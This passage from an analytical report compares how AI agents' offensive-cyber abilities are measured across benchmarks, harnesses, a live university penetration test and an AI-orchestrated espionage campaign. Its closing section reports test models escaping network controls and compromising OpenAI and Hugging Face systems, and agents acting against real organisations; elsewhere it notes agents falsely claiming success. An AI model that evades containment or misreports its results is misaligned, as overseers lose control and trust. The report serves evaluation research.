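AISI and Irregular suggest using cost per success to choose a budget limit. With a very small budget, this cost is high because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that will fail anyway. The lowest point is a sensible limit for avoiding waste, but the success rate may still be rising there, and an attacker with one valuable target might spend well beyond it. To estimate the most a model can do, Wei and colleagues recommend increasing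 attempts and rounds until success levels off, and publishing the evidence that it has.

### What developers and evaluators disclose

Published test reports vary in how fully they describe the agent's tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists what the agent received in ExploitBench, a test on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent had the source code, a description of the flaw, the repair, both compiled versions and the usual debugging tools. In Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated networks, the agent had a shell on a standard Kali Linux machine. AISI's post on Claude Mythos Preview says the testers gave the model network access and directed it to attack, but doesn't list its tools. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes a benchmark on real phones, databases and other systems, says that testers fix the tools, information, starting access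 and budget before each run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from that benchmark but doesn't give those settings.

The number of attempts varies as well. OpenAI combined the best progress from five attempts at each ExploitBench flaw. For Mythos Preview, AISI averaged its results over five attempts per puzzle and ten per network. Anthropic made five attempts per network with Sonnet 4.5. Irregular gives averages for some suites and the number of challenges solved at least once for others, but doesn't say how many times it ran each. Older documents differ even more. Wei and colleagues list 12 attempts per task in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

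AISI states its token limits most clearly: 2.5 million for easier puzzles, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for networks. OpenAI reports ExploitBench results at several levels of reasoning effort. Reasoning effort affects how much a model reasons as it works, while AISI's limit ends the whole attempt, so one can't be converted into the other.

Internet access is easy to overlook and can decide the result. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71 percent of their attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked the connection. Neither AISI's post on Mythos Preview nor Irregular's on GPT-6 Astra says whether agents could search the web. Readers also can't assume that a test was cut off from the internet, since OpenAI describes activity that reached the public internet during an AISI test of its models.

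The same two posts don't say whether the developer's safeguards were on. If safeguards lead to refusals, the score depends on how evaluators count them. Kassianik and colleagues counted them as failures. OpenAI's biology results include a score that counts them as successes, to get a cautious upper limit. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the same model's biological knowledge, left out the questions the model refused.

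One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how much the treatment of refusals can change a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 percent on 60 questions, or 90.0 percent with refusals and evasive answers counted as successes. That implies 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasions and six errors. Excluding those 16 questions would give 86 percent.

### One model, two evaluators

GPT-6 Astra reached 100 percent on ExploitBench in OpenAI's tests. In Irregular's tests, it solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38 percent). The results don't contradict each other, but they can't be combined or ranked.

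ExploitBench and FrontierCyber differ most obviously in their tasks. ExploitBench gives the agent the location of a flaw and the developers' fix, and the agent must use the flaw to take control of the program. FrontierCyber gives the agent a goal, such as reading a protected file on a current system, and the agent usually has to find a way in by itself.

The scoring rules differ just as much. ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 stages of progress, pools the stages reached over five attempts, and awards full marks if any attempt ends with the agent running its own code. If one attempt did this and the other four achieved nothing, ExploitBench would record 100 percent for that flaw, while an average over attempts would be 20 percent. Irregular's results on CyScenarioBench, its set of ten multi-stage attacks, show the same effect. Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average but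 solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

OpenAI says that exposure to published flaws during training may have inflated Astra's ExploitBench score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. OpenAI also changed its scoring method and test infrastructure after the previous model's system card, and these changes raised scores slightly.

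Scores published under the same benchmark name may come from different sets of tasks. Irregular ran 22 of its Atomic Challenges, which test single skills, on GPT-6 Astra, while Beam's developers ran 40 on their model. One evaluator can also publish different figures for the same model. AISI's April post gave Mythos Preview a success rate of 73 percent on expert puzzles, but according to the news site Digital Today, a later AISI report put it at 68.6 percent on the hardest set. The difference could come from different tasks, a newer version of the model or chance.

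Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more informative. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34 of the same 226, on the same version of the benchmark. Irregular insists that such runs also take place at the same time, because a flaw that was secret in June may be public by September.

### A common harness or the best one for each model

Irregular fixes the conditions of each challenge so that its results show differences between models. Kassianik and colleagues likewise ran all their models in one simple loop. Without such controls, it is hard to tell why scores rise. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hard challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60 percent by late autumn. But Irregular's harness changed along with the models over that period, and the company attributes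 the rise to better reasoning, training data and tools together.

A common harness may suit some models better than others. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 percentage points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, but on a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Qwen's lower scores coincided with answers that hit the output limit, which OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue. GPT-5.2 had a similar problem in the penetration-testing framework that ended a run whenever the model failed to call a tool. A ranking from such a harness partly measures how well each model fits the harness's rules. Sampling settings can also favor some models over others, and Irregular's draft account of its suite, *CyScenarioBench*, acknowledges that the company has not fully explored them.

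People concerned with risk have a different reason to tune the harness. Attackers don't have to use the evaluator's harness, so testing every model with the same one may underestimate what each can do. OpenAI says it tried several harnesses and prompts where relevant, and still calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". Wei and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure how much an attacker could improve the agent on a stated budget.

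Nobody knows when they have found the best harness. A score depends on how long engineers worked on the harness and how well they understood the model, so a company's own model may get more help than a competitor's. Choosing the highest score also favors lucky runs. If a rerun changes the outcome of 13 percent of 45 tasks, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points. Picking the best of five equally good harnesses would then raise the reported score by about four points on average. Evaluators can avoid most of this inflation by choosing the harness on practice tasks and measuring it on new ones. Wei and colleagues kept separate practice puzzles for training and workflow changes, but they used the test results to pick the best settings for their headline comparison.

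Small benchmarks make both approaches less reliable. Liu and Han estimate that a study with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points between harnesses only about half the time. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so a single run in each of two harnesses would often miss a difference large enough to matter.

Evaluators can publish both kinds of score. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, ARC Prize did this for ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar environments. The model GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, and 99 percent through a new adapter for its provider. noze objects that the higher figure measures a complete system instead of the model alone, but the lower figure also measures a complete system, though a less specialised one.

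For security tests, the common-harness score is the better basis for saying that one model has overtaken another, especially if evaluators repeat the runs and try a second harness. Developers deciding whether to release a model should give more weight to its score with a tuned harness and a large budget. If that score crosses a danger threshold and the common-harness score doesn't, they should act on the higher score, because attackers can choose their own harness.

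## Field trials, real attacks and incidents during testing

In a laboratory, researchers can restore the target and run the same agent again with one tool removed. On a live network they usually get a single run per agent, and after a real attack they have only the records the victim or the model's provider kept. These cases are more realistic than a benchmark, but they make it much harder to tell what any part of a harness contributed.

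### Ten professionals and eight agents on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten security professionals and eight AI agents look for flaws in the same live network of about 8,000 machines. This was Stanford University's computer science network, according to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, an account by Gray Swan, an AI security company that took part. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours. Both the professionals and the agents used the same kind of Kali Linux machine.

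Six of the agents ran in existing harnesses. The other two ran in versions of ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built for long penetration tests. Its supervisor keeps a task list and notes, and starts sub-agents when it finds something worth investigating. Up to eight can run at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the harness summarises the work, clears the conversation and starts another session. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

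Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational flaw to 8 for a critical one, plus points for technical complexity. With D for the difficulty of detecting the flaw and E for the difficulty of exploiting it, the complexity score was

D + E if the participant exploited the flaw, or D − 0.2E if the participant only confirmed it.

A low-severity flaw (2 points) with D = 2 and E = 8 was therefore worth 12 points if exploited and 2.4 if only confirmed.

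The better version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 findings it submitted were valid. The winner, with 111.4 points, had studied the network from outside before receiving the test machine. Without the unusual complexity score, ARTEMIS would still have come second on severity alone, but behind a different professional.

| Harness | Model | Valid findings | Score | Professionals beaten |
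|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mixed | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | 0 of 10 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | None | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | None | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 0 | 0 of 10 |

CyAgent is the harness from Cybench, and MAPTA is a multi-agent system for testing websites.

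These results come from 2025 models tested under favorable conditions. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks.

### Agents that shared a model

It is hard to tell how much the harness contributed to the result of the second-placed version of ARTEMIS, because no other agent used the same models. This version's supervisor alternated between five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and its sub-agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

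Five agents used GPT-5. Comparing ARTEMIS with Codex is the most informative, because ARTEMIS's sub-agents are a modified copy of Codex and the two differ mainly in the supervisor, memory and checking that ARTEMIS adds. GPT-5 scored 14.6 points more in ARTEMIS than in Codex, and beat five professionals instead of two.

Most of ARTEMIS's lead over Codex came from the complexity score. ARTEMIS had six valid findings and Codex had four. On severity alone, ARTEMIS led by only 29 points to 26, a gap equal to one medium-severity flaw.

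The agents also worked for very different lengths of time. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS used its full ten hours. Keeping an agent working is an advantage of a harness, but a simpler program might provide much of the same benefit. Researchers could test this by restarting Codex whenever it stops, for ten hours, and merging the findings. They would also need to run each agent several times, because Lin and colleagues ran each one only once.

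The zeros have different causes. MAPTA refused the task, although ARTEMIS had no refusals with the same model. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to harness and prompting. Incalmo had done well on simulated networks with another model, but it stalled while still surveying the university's network. The researchers blame its rigid sequence of tasks. If they are right, the result supports Anthropic's earlier warning that real networks would need new tools.

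Comparing the two agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 shows little about skill, because Claude Code also refused the task. CyAgent ran with both models, which allows a comparison of the models within the same harness. It had four valid findings with each, and its scores differed by only 4.2 points.

The researchers' conclusion that model strength explains the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS is doubtful. Switching between supervisors might have helped by bringing in different ideas, however strong each model was. Each version was also run only once, so the gap could be due to luck.

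On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of the puzzles with ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent with CyAgent. Those percentages match 18 and 17 of 37 puzzles, a difference of one. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance and did not expect ARTEMIS to help much on single-machine puzzles. The result agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that search and memory matter more in longer attacks.

### What the agents cost

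ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour with GPT-5 and about $59 an hour with the mixed models. Lin and colleagues compare these rates with about $60 an hour for a professional, based on an average American salary of $125,034 a year.

If spending was even throughout the run, ten hours of the GPT-5 version cost about $182, or $30 per valid finding. The mixed version cost about $66 per valid finding. The ten professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, or about $87 per finding at the salary rate and $290 at the $2,000 the researchers paid each of them. But the findings varied in value, and the professionals' average score of 61 was higher than the GPT-5 version's.

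The agents' cost figures also include only the fees for using the models. During the runs, one researcher watched the agents constantly and a member of the IT department monitored the network, and someone had to check the reports afterward. Five of the 11 findings from the GPT-5 version were false or duplicates, compared with two of the professionals' 71. A company that tests its network every week might manage with less supervision, but it would still have to pay someone to weed out the false alarms.

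### How the lack of a browser helped and hurt

ARTEMIS worked from the command line and could not use a graphical browser. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page that anyone on the network could open. ARTEMIS found the same page, reported minor faults in its settings and moved on. In another case, a web server sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately, but ARTEMIS took the server's normal response as proof of a successful login.

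The same limitation helped ARTEMIS on an older server. Modern browsers would not load the server's outdated page, so the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and found a critical flaw. These cases suggest that an agent with both a browser and the command line would find more than an agent with only one of them, though nobody tested ARTEMIS with a browser.

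Lin and colleagues also chose four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and gave its GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail. ARTEMIS then found each flaw at least once, but succeeded in only 8 of the 20 trials. The researchers conclude that it has more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting it. But the results were erratic. ARTEMIS found the remote-control flaw when told only which machine to examine, and missed it when given the most detailed hints.

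A smaller comparison by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz had a similar result. An agent and a human analyst each tried to find out why a cloud server had made an unusual request. SC Media reports that the agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding the cause, while the analyst searched more thoroughly for hidden pages and found an exposed control panel within about five minutes. This is one case with a 2025 model, and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* says that newer models are more capable. It also says that agents tend to report false successes when there is no clear sign of a real one. ARTEMIS's false login and the imaginary flags in Peng and colleagues' tests are examples.

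### Advice from a chatbot, or an agent that runs commands

In the Stanford trial, every agent could run its own commands. Two studies by the research organisation RAND used the same set of challenges, first with people who could consult AI and then with an agent that did the work itself.

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). This randomised trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had none. The participants attempted three complete attacks.

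The gains from AI access were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but that difference was also not significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, and 40 percent of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

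In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when a program stopped responding.

The later study used newer models and a harness that ran commands without waiting for a person, and RAND's researchers replaced the participants. Nobody tested the 2025 models in Claude Code or the 2026 models as chatbots, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tools and how much from the models.

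Tools probably contributed. A person using a chatbot has to understand the advice, type the command and decide which part of the output to send back, which is slower and less reliable than using a harness. An agent runs the commands itself and receives every error message in full. GPT-5 was one of the models that gave RAND's participants little measurable help, but as an agent in ARTEMIS it outscored half of the professionals on a real network. The tasks and prompts were too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that some 2025 models could do more than RAND's participants got them to do.

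Newer models probably made a large difference too. The participants could run commands and had up to eight hours, but better tools would not have supplied ideas that the model could not produce. In Anthropic's tests on simulated networks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made progress with a plain shell where Sonnet 3.5 had stopped. RAND probably measured the combined effect of tools and models, rather than that of either alone.

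The missing test is to run GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in a current coding harness on RAND's challenges. This would be inexpensive and would show how much the 2025 models could do with direct control. Giving new participants a 2026 model as a chatbot would show how much the newer models help without direct control, but recruiting the participants would cost more.

Sperisen and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their claim that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. Their prompts required no expertise, but they didn't test any novices, who might not notice that a program has hung or that the agent has wrongly announced success. They also saw one model save time and money by using progress that another had left on the target, so at least some attempts didn't start from a clean target, and the reported times and costs may be somewhat too low.

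Results from a competition suggest that beginners don't always benefit from agents. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Experienced teams did much better with agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. Unlike RAND's participants, these teams presumably chose whether to use AI, so the teams with and without it may have differed in other ways. The agents and the degree of human control probably varied too. Even so, the results are a reason to test RAND's claim about novices with actual novices.

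### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes real attacks that relied on a harness. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it considers Chinese state-sponsored. The attackers had built a partly autonomous system around Claude Code that carried out successive stages of the attacks with little human direction. Anthropic estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the work was automated.

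The attackers' programs included open-source security tools that anyone can download. In a later analysis of misuse, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as actors it rated as medium-risk. Anthropic concluded that the campaign stood out because an agent coordinated the attack. It expects harnesses to increasingly distinguish dangerous attackers from others.

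The conclusion is plausible, and the results for ARTEMIS and Codex partly support it. But the risk score is Anthropic's own judgement, so it isn't independent evidence that the harness made the attack more dangerous. Confirming this would require knowing how the same people would have done with the same tools but no agent, or with a weaker model in the same harness.

*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, largely accepts Anthropic's account. It emphasises how quickly the agents worked, since human operators can spend hours or days on the same steps. That speed explains why attackers would want such a harness, but the analysis doesn't independently confirm what happened.

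Other specialists were sceptical, and the security researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's report "marketing guff". Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses) that other organisations can search for in their logs. BleepingComputer asked the company for technical information and received no answer. Another critic said existing detection systems would probably recognise the open-source tools anyway.

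The lack of traces is the more serious objection, because without them outsiders can't check how much the agents did. Anthropic had an unusually good view of the requests to its own model, but it also benefits when people believe the model is powerful. The point about detection matters to defenders, but it doesn't contradict the claim about automation. Familiar tools may be easy to recognise and still do damage at organisations that aren't watching for them.

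*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises two further objections. Some researchers thought that agents of the time couldn't carry out such an attack, and critics pointed out that only a few of dozens of attempts had succeeded. In later tests, AISI has seen newer models complete long attacks on simulated networks. These results weaken the general doubt about agents' capability, but they don't verify Anthropic's account of this campaign.

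The threat may be serious even though few attacks succeeded, because an attacker who can try dozens of targets with little effort may need only a few successes. These results also don't show how often AI attacks succeed in general, because nobody knows how many similar campaigns failed or succeeded without being detected. It is also unclear how well human attackers would have done against the same organisations.

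If Anthropic's account is accurate, a general coding agent and freely available tools were enough to break into some real organisations with limited human direction. The case would therefore show that such attacks are possible, but it can't show how much any single tool mattered. The attackers changed the model, the tools and the division of labour together, and there is no record of the same attack with one tool missing.

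### Network access in two test incidents

Two incidents in 2026 show that an agent's network access can have consequences outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation that deliberately gave them open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in its internal evaluations got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

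AISI had granted the access, but OpenAI had tried to prevent it. Readers therefore need evidence from network logs to know whether agents in a supposedly offline test stayed offline.

AISI gave agents internet access partly so that they could download the tools they needed. Evaluators could install those tools beforehand or allow downloads only from approved sources, but the test would then be less like an attack by someone with full internet access. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

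The 10 runs in 122 don't give a rate that applies elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, some of the tasks had faulty instructions, and one model accounted for 17 of the 19 recorded actions. Later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. To measure the effect of network access, evaluators would have to run the same models on the same tasks with open and restricted connections, using simulated outside services so that no real person or organisation is exposed.
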